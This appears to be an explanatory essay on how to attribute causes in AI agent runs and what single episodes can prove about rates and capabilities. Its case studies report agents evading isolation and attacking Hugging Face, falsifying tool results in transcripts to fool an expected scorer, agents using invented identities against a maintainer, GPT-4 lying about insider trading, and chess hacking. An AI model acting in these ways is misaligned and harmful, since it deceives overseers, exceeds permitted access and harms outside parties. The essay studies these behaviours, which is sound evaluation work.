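The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision only because the agent has to decide again when the software redraws the lookup and continues the run from there. The effect of an early step always includes the randomness of every later step, so its size cannot show where the outcome was decided. Shah's solution is a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the table this is the decision, after which no redraw rescues the run.

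The rule depends on having enough continuations. If a late step would rescue the run only occasionally, a small sample may leave zero inside its interval, and the rule will select an earlier step. Redrawing the agent's responses can also miss a cause that lies in what the agent reads. If the agent always issued a refund after reading the hidden instruction, every row of the table would show 100% and no step would appear to matter. The evaluator would have to replace the message to identify it as the cause. For the same reason, redrawing the agent's decision after it has read the note cannot show whether the note helped, so the evaluator has to change what the agent reads.

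### When two steps fail together

Shah tested the method on an artificial example in which the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Shah reports a total effect of 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If the software redraws both steps, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If it keeps one recorded mistake and redraws the other step, the run fails 30% of the time. If it keeps both mistakes, the run always fails.

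Fixing either mistake alone therefore cuts the failure rate by 70 points. Adding the two effects gives 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the rate by only 91. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared result, removes the double counting. It adds the recorded steps one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each step with the average increase in the failure rate it produces.

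The mistake that comes first in the order raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, an increase of 21 points. The other then raises it to 100%, an increase of 70. Each mistake comes first in half the orders, so each receives (21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points, and together they account for the full 91-point increase. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence. Long runs have too many orders to try them all, so the software samples some at random.

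These results show that the calculations recover a cause when the evaluator has planted it. Shah also tested the method on an artificial three-step example with the crucial decision in the middle, and it found that decision. Neither example involved a real agent with an independently known cause. Shah's demonstrations with agents use simulated tools, because a real refund or a deleted file would be hard to undo between continuations.

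### Restoring the run accurately

A rerun is informative only if the restored run matches the original apart from the intended change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make this the centre of a proposed reporting standard. They argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should continue the same agent from the same restored state, with only that part of the history changed. If that is impractical for each case, the evaluator may use an estimation method validated against cases tested this way.

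They group the possible changes into four kinds, each of which has a counterpart in the notes example:

| Change to the history | What it could mean for the notes file |
|---|---|
| Healed history: repair an error the agent made or read | If a wrong note preceded a failure, correct the note and continue |
| Provenance swap: keep the text but change its apparent source | Present the same note as a message from the user |
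| Placebo: substitute harmless text of the same length | Replace the note with an equally long one about something else |
| Counterfactual injection: insert something that did not occur | Insert the note into a failed run that had no file |

Hiding the note altogether is the simplest change, but an agent that opens an empty file may waste time trying to find out why it is empty. The placebo avoids this, and it also checks whether the note's content mattered rather than the pause to read a file. Injection tests the claim from the other side, by asking whether the note would have rescued a run that failed without it. (Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe injection mainly as a way to insert errors, stale values or summaries, but it works equally well for useful information.)

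Changing where a claim appears to come from can affect how a model treats it. In one earlier study, moving identical wrong claims from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. An evaluator who moves a note to test it may therefore change more than intended.

The result also depends on the point from which the evaluator restores the run. If the evaluator deletes the note from the history after the agent has acted on it, the agent's files still contain the result of that action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend branching before the event whenever it may have changed the environment as well as the conversation, which in the notes example means before the agent opened the file. They cite a benchmark of successive bug repairs in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when all the earlier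 ones had been properly repaired, but 36.5% when they continued from the program as their own earlier work had left it.

### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

To test whether restored states can be trusted, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Each restored copy matched its snapshot exactly, according to a digital fingerprint of the saved data. They also gave each restored process the same random seed as the original run.

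The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the original run had already used part of that sequence by the time of the snapshot. The restored copies started again from the beginning, so their tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Once the snapshot also recorded the position in the sequence, no states diverged at either failure rate.

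Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed this fault, because they all had it. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because the script repeated each failed call until it worked and every run ended with the same grade. The fault was different in a second environment, where the software kept an old database in memory and silently ignored the restored file until the researchers cleared the old database.

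Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run with no edit. The agreement required depends on the claim. If the evaluator wants to follow one exact path, every event has to match. If the claim is about how often the agent succeeds from the restored point, restored and original runs only need the same distribution of outcomes. Exact replay may be impossible for a model on a company's servers. In a small check, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds through one such service, and none of the four comparable pairs of responses matched, while all 34 calls to a model on their own system did.

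None of the methods they examined, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, reports such a certificate, although Shah proposes reporting how often replayed actions match. They don't apply the full standard in their own experiments either, and nobody has shown how often a flaw like the missing random position changes what a real agent does. Checking for such a flaw still takes little effort, and an evaluator who skips the check may attribute to the note a difference that came from a tool failing at a different moment.

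### Testing the note

In the notes example, the evaluator should restore the run to just before the agent opens the file and continue it several times with nothing changed. If most of these continuations fail, the recorded success depended a good deal on luck, even with the note available. The evaluator should then run the same number of continuations with a placebo note in the file. If the agent usually succeeds with the real note and usually fails with the placebo, the note affected the agent's chance of success from that point in the run.

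With only one continuation of each kind, any difference between them could be due to chance. Running many continuations makes it possible to measure the effect, subject to the usual sample-size requirements. The measured effect is specific to one moment of one run. The agent had already reached a particular state by then, and perhaps only a few runs ever reach a state in which the note is useful. The result therefore supports the explanation of this episode but does not establish that the file raises the success rate from the start of the task.

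### Backup causes and sufficient causes

Suppose the agent still succeeds with the note hidden, because it finds the same step in the project's documentation. The rerun shows that the success did not depend on the note. But the transcript shows that in the recorded run the agent got the step from the note and never opened the documentation. Philosophers call this preemption. The note led to the success, and the documentation was a backup that would have led to it if the note had been missing.

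The evaluator can test whether the note supplied the step by hiding the relevant page of the documentation in both sets of continuations. This does not change the recorded path, because the agent never read that page. If the agent now succeeds with the note and fails without it, the note was supplying the step. However, the result no longer shows that the agent needed the note under the original conditions, where the page was available. Removing enough alternatives can make almost any source look essential, so the evaluator has to report what was removed from the continuations.

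An episode is overdetermined if the agent reads both the note and the documentation and either would have been enough on its own. Hiding only one of them changes nothing, so testing one source at a time would suggest that neither helped. Their influence shows only when both are hidden. The Shapley value would give each source half the credit, because each makes the difference in one of the two orders in which they can be added.

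It would give the same equal split in the preemption case, though, because it depends only on which combinations of sources lead to success, not on which source the agent opened. The evaluator needs the transcript for that information, as well as the reruns.

The same difficulty arises with failures. Ma and colleagues describe a run with four attempts at one task, each with its own plan and mistakes. A different correction might have rescued each attempt, so the annotators had no single decisive step to mark. In one attempt, the coordinating agent told another agent to click a control that did not exist, and the other agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem, so blaming either agent alone would be arbitrary.

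Yeh and colleagues note that mistakes in complex tasks often accumulate until correcting any one of them would no longer save the run. Such a run has no decisive error under Who&When's definition. Yeh and colleagues instead count every step that contains an error that is never corrected and contributes to the failure. That definition fits accumulated mistakes better, but someone still has to judge from the transcript whether an error contributed.

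### Evidence from inside the model

A rerun can show that the note mattered, but not how the model used it. To find out how, researchers examine activations, the numbers a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a step contains the decisive error.

Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the Who&When transcripts. The small model Qwen 7B correctly identified the step where the error occurred in at most 14.3% of the shorter runs under any of three ways of asking, while a probe on its activations identified it in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model contains information it does not express. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, so its accuracy may partly reflect where errors tend to occur in this benchmark. Information that a probe can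 extract may also play no part in the model's answer.

To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher runs the model, overwrites some of its activations partway through, lets the computation finish and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. The new values may come from a run on a different text, or the researcher may remove the part of the activity that encodes a particular feature. Zheng and colleagues did something similar by feeding the internal signals that best located the error into the parts of the model that write its answer. This raised Qwen 7B's score from 14.3% to 30.2%, which shows that the signals can improve the answer when fed in this way, but not that the model normally relies on them.

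Disturbing a model's activity often changes what it writes, so an intervention may change the output even if the model didn't use the information being tested. For every claim that a model used a particular piece of information, Eftekharizadeh's falsification standard therefore requires comparing the intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but lacks that information. Only the difference between their effects counts as evidence.

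Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to test whether the models' explanations drew on the supposed expert's opinion, which they hardly ever mentioned. One test copied activity from the computation that produced the answer into the computation that produced the explanation. This moved the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activity from a run with a different expert opinion moved it by 0.189, so nearly all the movement came from inserting foreign activity of any kind rather than from carrying the opinion across.

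The main test used a probe-like procedure to find a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named, then altered the activity along that direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the procedure recovered the expert's choice almost perfectly, and the alteration had a larger effect than one along a random direction of similar shape. Eftekharizadeh also ran a check many studies would omit, repeating the procedure with the option labels scrambled so that the resulting direction could not encode the expert's choice. Altering the activity along this direction still produced 61% to 76% of the effect.

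To pass, an effect had to be distinguishable from zero, and the upper confidence limit for the share of it that a control reproduced had to be below one half. The control's effect also had to be small compared with the effect of actually changing the expert's opinion. None of the three main models passed. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one of the two interventions, with an effect about 0.05% as large as that of actually changing the opinion.

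Eftekharizadeh then measured how much each intervention had altered the model's activity. The real edits in Llama-3.2-1B were about 3 times as large as the edits with scrambled labels and 12 times as large as those along a random direction. Their size alone could explain their larger effect, so the one positive result remains ambiguous. Changing the expert's opinion had also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer that the model was explaining, and the experiment could not separate these two changes. Eftekharizadeh kept the original criterion and reported the pass together with both problems. The failures do not prove that the explanations ignored the expert, since the models might have used the information in a way that these tests could not detect.

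An internal test of the notes example would have to meet the same standard. The evaluator could replace the activations that represent the note with activations from a run with a different note, and see whether the agent's next command changed. A suitable control would be a note that gives the same step in different words, and the two edits would have to be about the same size. The test requires access to the model's activations, which companies seldom give to outside evaluators. It would also cover only one decision in a run that may contain hundreds, so the evaluator would still need the rerun to learn whether a different command at that point would have made the agent fail.

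## Claims that one episode can settle, and claims that need a rate

Reruns can establish that the note produced the success in one run. Evaluators usually want to claim something broader, but only some broader claims follow from a single episode. The table lists six claims about the notes example, in order of how much evidence they require.

| Claim | In the notes example | Can one verified episode settle it? |
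|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | In this run the agent read the note and solved the task | Yes |
| Possibility | A run of this agent with this file can end in success | Yes |
| False guarantee | It is false that no run of this agent will ever solve this task | Yes |
| Rate | The agent solves the task in 30% of runs with the file | No |
| Difference | The agent succeeds more often with the file than without it | No |
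| Tendency | The agent tends to consult notes when it is free to ignore them | No |

Let *p* be the probability that a run under given conditions contains the event. One run that contains it shows that *p* > 0, which establishes that the event is possible and refutes an absolute guarantee that it never happens (*p* = 0). But one occurrence is compatible with every value of *p* above zero, so it cannot establish a rate. It also gives no information about runs under other conditions, so a claim that two conditions differ needs runs under both. To establish a tendency, the evaluator has to measure how readily the system produces the event across a range of situations and defend the choice of situations.

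The claim that the note caused this success ranks with occurrence, although verifying it takes reruns as well as a transcript.

If the episode came from the only run anyone had made, it would make rates below 2.5% implausible. But people usually find striking episodes by searching through many runs. A behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 1,000 has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 1,000 runs and a 99% chance in 5,000. The transcript looks the same whether it came from the first run or the five-thousandth, so a reader who doesn't know how many runs were searched cannot set even a lower limit on the rate.

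One failure disproves an absolute guarantee, however many runs it took to find, but the number of runs matters when a guarantee allows some failures. Suppose a developer promises that an agent will misbehave in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. If an evaluator makes 100 runs and one goes wrong, that is strong evidence against the promise, because the chance of seeing any failure would be at most 1% if the promise were true. Over 1,000 runs that chance rises to nearly 10%, so a single failure is only weak evidence against the promise.

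A counterexample refutes a guarantee only if it meets the guarantee's conditions. For example, if a guarantee covers a product with its safety filters on, a run with the filters off cannot refute it.

### What verification has to cover

The inference from one verified episode to such a claim is simple, so nearly all the doubt is about whether the episode was verified correctly. If an evaluator misreads one transcript in a hundred, a measured success rate may change from 30% to 29%. But if a claim rests on a single transcript and the evaluator misreads it, the claim loses all its evidence.

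The evaluator has to check that the record is genuine and that the conditions were as described. For example, accounts of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker are false if they say the model acted unaided.

The description of the event needs checking too. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI deception with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water bird". We can accept that she made both signs, but the episode alone cannot verify the more exciting claim that she combined them to name something new, since she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Similarly, in an AI evaluation,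 it is easier to verify that a model wrote a false statement than that it lied.

### An existence proof kept within bounds

The simulated insider-trading study by Scheurer and colleagues is an example of how to limit a claim of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 manage a share portfolio and pressured it with a message from a manager about the company's poor results. A message from an employee gave it an inside tip about a profitable trade. The researchers had warned GPT-4 in its instructions that management would be unhappy to discover insider trading.

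*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, reports that GPT-4 acted on the tip more often than not. When asked about inside information afterwards, it gave another justification for the trade more than 80% of the time. The "single example" was therefore a single scenario that the researchers ran many times. They had rates for that scenario, but without a sample of scenarios they could not estimate how often a model would behave this way in practice. They called the result an existence proof, which is as much as one scenario can support.

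Other writers have treated the study less carefully. The review cites it among evidence for a claim about tendency, that models "display these strategic tendencies to some extent". Summerfield and colleagues object that in such scenarios the researchers supply both the goal and an unethical route to it, so the model may just be playing the part it was given. This is a serious objection to a claim about tendency, but the existence claim still holds if the report describes the pressure and the tip. A claim about tendency would need varied scenarios, like the insider-trading set that *The Secret Agenda* (2025) later built on the same framework.

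### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

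The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators could not do reruns with it. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though METR reports that any redaction important to the conclusions is marked in the text.

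The investigators also had to find out what share of the activity they were seeing. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI checked about 300 messages concerning the attack and could trace only 25% to agents in that set. It then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and traced 93 to a specific action in the new transcripts and six more to a likely author.

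OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Evidence from the victim, together with the agents' messages and transcripts, leaves little doubt that the attack happened, that such an attack is possible under those conditions, and that the isolation failed.

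The percentages of agents that took part do not measure how often such incidents occur. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack joined in. The 700 agents that joined in total were less than 4% of all those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The agents read one another's messages and copied one another's work, so their 700 decisions to join belong to one incident.

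The conclusions about motive, meaning the reasons that agents wrote down as they worked, are less secure. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had found a way to produce the right answer without doing the task, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject the answer. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In July, The Decoder had reported that the goal was to steal test solutions.

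That conclusion draws partly on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

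The investigators relied on the same model for most of their analysis because the transcripts were far too long to read in full. It made errors that took them some time to notice. Copies of it had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. A search of all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Anyone who published one of the ten without checking it would have had a good chance of reporting something that never happened.

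### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Agents assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read the transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made the recorded result of a tool call differ from the real one. The alterations were small tests that investigators could easily recognise. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, and they saw no sign that any agent had rewritten earlier parts of its transcript.

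METR argues that if agents had learned to make large alterations and hide them, some cases of intermediate severity should also have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but the search had missed at least one known alteration, and the investigators accept that they may have missed others.

A few false transcript entries cast little doubt on an attack that Hugging Face recorded independently, but they are a bigger problem for claims that something did not happen. For example, the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by humans. One verified serious attempt would refute the claim that no agent made one, but finding none does not prove the claim, because the agents could alter the transcripts.

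### What the investigation left open

The agreed scope did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had generally tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators did not test that explanation.

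Shortly before the investigation, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations into the root causes of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. Retraining a model without parts of its data would help show which parts produced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Most of this work would be measuring rates and comparing conditions, which investigators could hardly do with recordings of one incident.

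METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not the only case of its kind, but the 44 incidents do not give a rate either, because the total number of runs is unknown.

### Ten runs in 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), also from August, gives a denominator of 122 runs, which tested seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

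Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. This rate comes from one test under unusual conditions. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to stay away from real people, and in some runs the prompt wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. In other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI's technical report gives five possible contributing factors. The data cannot show how much internet access or the missing filters contributed, because there were no runs without internet access or with the filters on for comparison.

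The interval is also valid only if the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. If, as an extreme case, only two of the ten runs went wrong independently and the others followed from them, the interval for two in 122 would be about 0.2% to 6%, so the dependence could matter more than the sampling error.

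Pooling the models also hides a difference between them. Nine of the ten runs came from the 43 that used Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, and one came from the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs. Fisher's test gives p of about 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test assumes the runs are independent, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value implies if several Mythos 5 agents were building on what an earlier one had left behind.

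AISI claims only what this supports. It describes the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new" and adds that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts or outside testing.

### When an existence claim is worth making

A language model has a non-zero chance of producing almost any text, so an existence claim may not seem worth making.

Some existence claims are easy to establish but tell us little. In one study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this may show only that models tend to follow instructions, which nobody had doubted.

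Observing an event shows more than that its probability is above zero. A 50-token passage in which each token had a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing would turn up about once in 10¹⁵⁰ runs, so nobody would ever see it. When an event occurs at least once in *n* independent runs, rates much below 0.025/*n* are hard to believe, which for 122 runs means rates much below about 1 in 5,000. This works only for a kind of event that someone could have described in advance, because the exact wording of any long transcript is extremely improbable.

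Even a very low rate matters if people had assumed the event would not happen. OpenAI designed its experiment assuming that agents could not communicate with one another. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not expected to need explicit instructions against targeting real people. In each case, one verified episode showed that the assumption was unsafe. AISI did not need a precise rate to decide to monitor its evaluations as they run and to require a justification for internet access.

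A low rate can also matter if the event is severe. If 1 agent in 10,000 would independently start an attack on another company, an experiment with 30,000 agents would produce three attacks on average, and at least one about 95% of the time. Formatting errors at the same rate would hardly be worth reporting. The severity of an event can justify precautions while someone measures its rate.

The notes example involves no danger, so how much it matters as an existence claim depends on what people believed beforehand. One verified success would correct evaluators who had thought the agent could not do the task even with notes. Evaluators who had expected occasional success would learn little from seeing one, and would want to know how reliably the agent could repeat it.

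## The argument from one episode to a capability

When evaluators write that a model "can" do something, they usually mean more than that it did so once. If they have only one explained episode, they need an argument that leads from the episode to the capability:

1. The system succeeded at the task.
2. Mechanism *M* produced the success.
3. *M* belongs to the system under evaluation. It did not come from the evaluator, a leaked answer or luck.
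4. *M* would work again under the stated conditions.

If all four premises hold, the system has the capability under those conditions. In the notes example, *M* is a chain of steps: the agent gets stuck, looks in the file, recognises that a note applies to its problem, carries out the missing step and finishes the task. The evaluator knows that the run succeeded, and can test whether the note mattered by rerunning the episode with the note hidden. The evaluator will find it harder to tell how much of the success was the agent's own work and how often the chain would run to completion. How often it must do so for the system to have the capability depends on what "capability" means.

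### One success or reliable success

On the weakest reading of "can", the first premise is enough, because a system was able to do whatever it has done. In 1976 the philosopher Anthony Kenny objected to this reading with the case of an unskilled darts player who hits the target by luck. Kenny held that she is not able to hit it, because ability requires control.

Mandelkern (2024) defends the weak reading for single acts in *Chance, Ability, and Control*. His example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye in darts about once in a thousand throws. If we ask how likely Susie is to be able to hit the bullseye at 3 pm, the natural answer is 0.1%. But if ability required control, the answer would be zero, since we already know she has no control over where the dart lands.

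Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, argues that success entails ability only in the past tense. Someone who has done a thing was able to do it, but there are counterexamples to the rule that whoever does a thing can do it. Boylan's earlier *Abilities and Success* (2019) explains why the rule is tempting. Once a golfer has sunk a putt, we have to concede that she was able to, but "I can sink this", said before the putt, is a much stronger claim. By the same reasoning, an evaluator may write that the agent was able to solve the task in the recorded run, but "the agent can solve the task" needs more support.

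These philosophers disagree about particular acts at particular times. Mandelkern takes it as obvious that doing something once does not show that one can do it in general. Evaluation reports nearly always claim the general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two further distinctions. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but not the intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Abilities also differ in the range of circumstances in which a person can use them. One tennis player may be able to serve only on a good court in still air, while another can serve almost anywhere.

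Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make reliability part of the definition of a capability. Roughly, they hold that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a way of prompting the model, under which outputs best explained as directed at doing X reliably succeed across many examples of the task.

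They propose a behavioural test, and their use of the word "tried" does not commit them to the view that models have intentions. If a model is adding when it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question would answer correctly but fail the first part of the test. One told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57, but would fail the second part.

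Harding and Sharadin accept a lower threshold of reliability for some harmful capabilities, since a model that writes hate speech under even one set of circumstances may already be a concern. The weak reading is therefore useful for assessing risks, but not for assessing skills in general.

Harding and Sharadin also require reliability across a range of examples, and the notes experiment has only one task. An evaluator could limit the claim to that task, but Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural test is hard to apply to a very specific capability, because almost any change to the input may make it a different task.

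### Two readings in numbers

Evaluators can express the two readings of "can" as two probabilities. For a given task, pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

Both equal *p* when *k* is 1, but they soon diverge. If the agent's true success rate with the notes file is 30%, they come to:

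| Runs (*k*) | pass@*k* | pass^*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

An agent with a 7% success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, but it would need a 93% success rate to have an even chance of succeeding in all ten. If an agent succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95% interval for its success rate is 7% to 65%. Its chance of at least one success in three runs (pass@3) could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 96%, and its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) anywhere from 0.03% to 28%.

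As *k* grows, pass@*k* approaches 100% for any system with a non-zero chance of success. Treating one success as enough to show a capability amounts to using pass@*k* with no limit on *k*. Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, to show why this is too generous. If UNIFORM's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens and the answer to a sum is one of them, its pass@*k* on that sum exceeds 99.99% for a million attempts, yet nobody would say it can do arithmetic.

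Pass@*k*, with a sensible limit on *k*, suits tasks where failures do little harm and someone can recognise a success. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent ten times and keep the version that passes, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. An airline's customer service agent has to handle every request correctly, so pass^*k* is the better measure. Kirgis and colleagues' figure for τ-Bench Airline is a pass^5, the share of tasks an agent solved on all five attempts.

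Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, repeated enough runs to show the gap in practice. Each task in their benchmark is a simulated system, or world, such as two populations that compete for a hidden resource. The agent buys experiments from a limited budget and writes equations to describe the system. It solves the world if its final equations accurately predict experiments it has never seen. Four of the nine agents attempted each of a set of worlds three times:

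| Agent | Worlds | Average success rate | Solved at least once in three | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 62% | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 48% | 14 (70%) | 7 (35%) |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 22% | 25 (31%) | 11 (14%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 20% | 22 (28%) | 10 (13%) |

The first two agents repeated only one world from each of the benchmark's 20 domains, so their rows are not comparable with the other two. In each row, the number of worlds the agent solved at least once is about twice the number it solved every time. One could accurately report that GPT-6 Astra "can solve" 16 of these worlds, if "can" means at least once, or 8, if it means every time.

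### What counts as success

The first premise depends on how the evaluator defines success. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models played chess against a powerful program and, according to the researchers, often hacked the game. The model o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the researchers also counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Bad play could therefore have been counted as successful hacking.

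A numerical threshold can have a similar effect. For most worlds in UNSATZ, an agent solves the world if its prediction error is below a tenth of the system's variation. By the benchmark's rule, the nine agents solved 230 of 720 worlds in the main experiment. They would have solved 115 with a limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1, and 381 with a limit of 0.3. An evaluator who rests a claim on one success should check whether it would still count under a slightly stricter rule.

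The task must also resemble the claimed capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin says he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If we test him only on Yuan dynasty vases, his successes support his claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can reach the right answer without working in the way the task intended. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) measured how often agents give a correct diagnosis without having looked at the evidence for it. They planted a fault in a working data system, showed the agent a symptom and asked which object caused it.

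In one example, a dashboard reports daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates contains the previous day's rates. The evidence is in three tables. One agent inspects the exchange rates and the payments and traces the error through to the revenue figure. Another reads little more than the dashboard figure and a log, then also names the exchange-rate table as the cause. An evaluator who graded only the answers would give both agents full marks.

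Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer unsupported if the agent inspected less than half of the accepted path of evidence. Seven proprietary models attempted 64 tasks twice each. On average, a model found the right cause 48% of the time, and 18% of its correct answers were unsupported. The most accurate model had the lowest unsupported share, 14.8%, but the least accurate had only a slightly higher one, 16.0%. The highest share was 23.1%.

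All 75 unsupported answers came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message, and none came from the 105 correct diagnoses of faults that raised no error. In an earlier pilot, GPT-5 always found the cause when an error message revealed the name of a changed column, although it inspected only 37% of the evidence on average in those cases. When the researchers withheld the logs and made the problem description vaguer, both accuracy and lucky guessing fell.

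In many of these runs, the agent probably identified the source of the fault by reading its name in the error text. This method is useful and would work again whenever the error text names the source, but it would fail on a fault that raised no error. Success by this method does not show that the agent can trace a fault through a data system.

Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what an agent inspected and not what caused its answer, so the 18% is not an exact rate of guessing. An agent could open every relevant table and still guess. It could also find the cause by a valid route that the benchmark does not recognise. In 7 of the 64 tasks, they report, an agent that followed a single shortest route could give a correct answer that looks unsupported.

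### Whose success it was

In the popular version of the TaskRabbit story, GPT-4 could get past a CAPTCHA by hiring a person. That requires at least a plan to hire someone, the use of a website to do it, and a message that persuades the worker. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, so GPT-4 contributed only the message in which it pretended to be blind, and possibly the general idea of getting help.

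The researcher's suggestion of TaskRabbit weakens the claim more than the browsing does. The browsing was arguably incidental, because the model could have done it itself if its harness had included a web browser. The suggestion was part of the plan, so a tool of that sort could not have replaced it. The researcher may also have hinted at the lie, which we can't rule out because the prompts are not public. The episode supports, at most, the claim that GPT-4 could write a persuasive false excuse as part of a plan to which a human had contributed. This is a much narrower capability than the one in the headlines, though it may still have been worth reporting.

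A leaked answer raises a different problem, because the mechanism may really be inside the model. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning and found that it had largely memorised one of the test sets, a collection of cause-and-effect pairs. They also describe an older model, BERT, which did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples where those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

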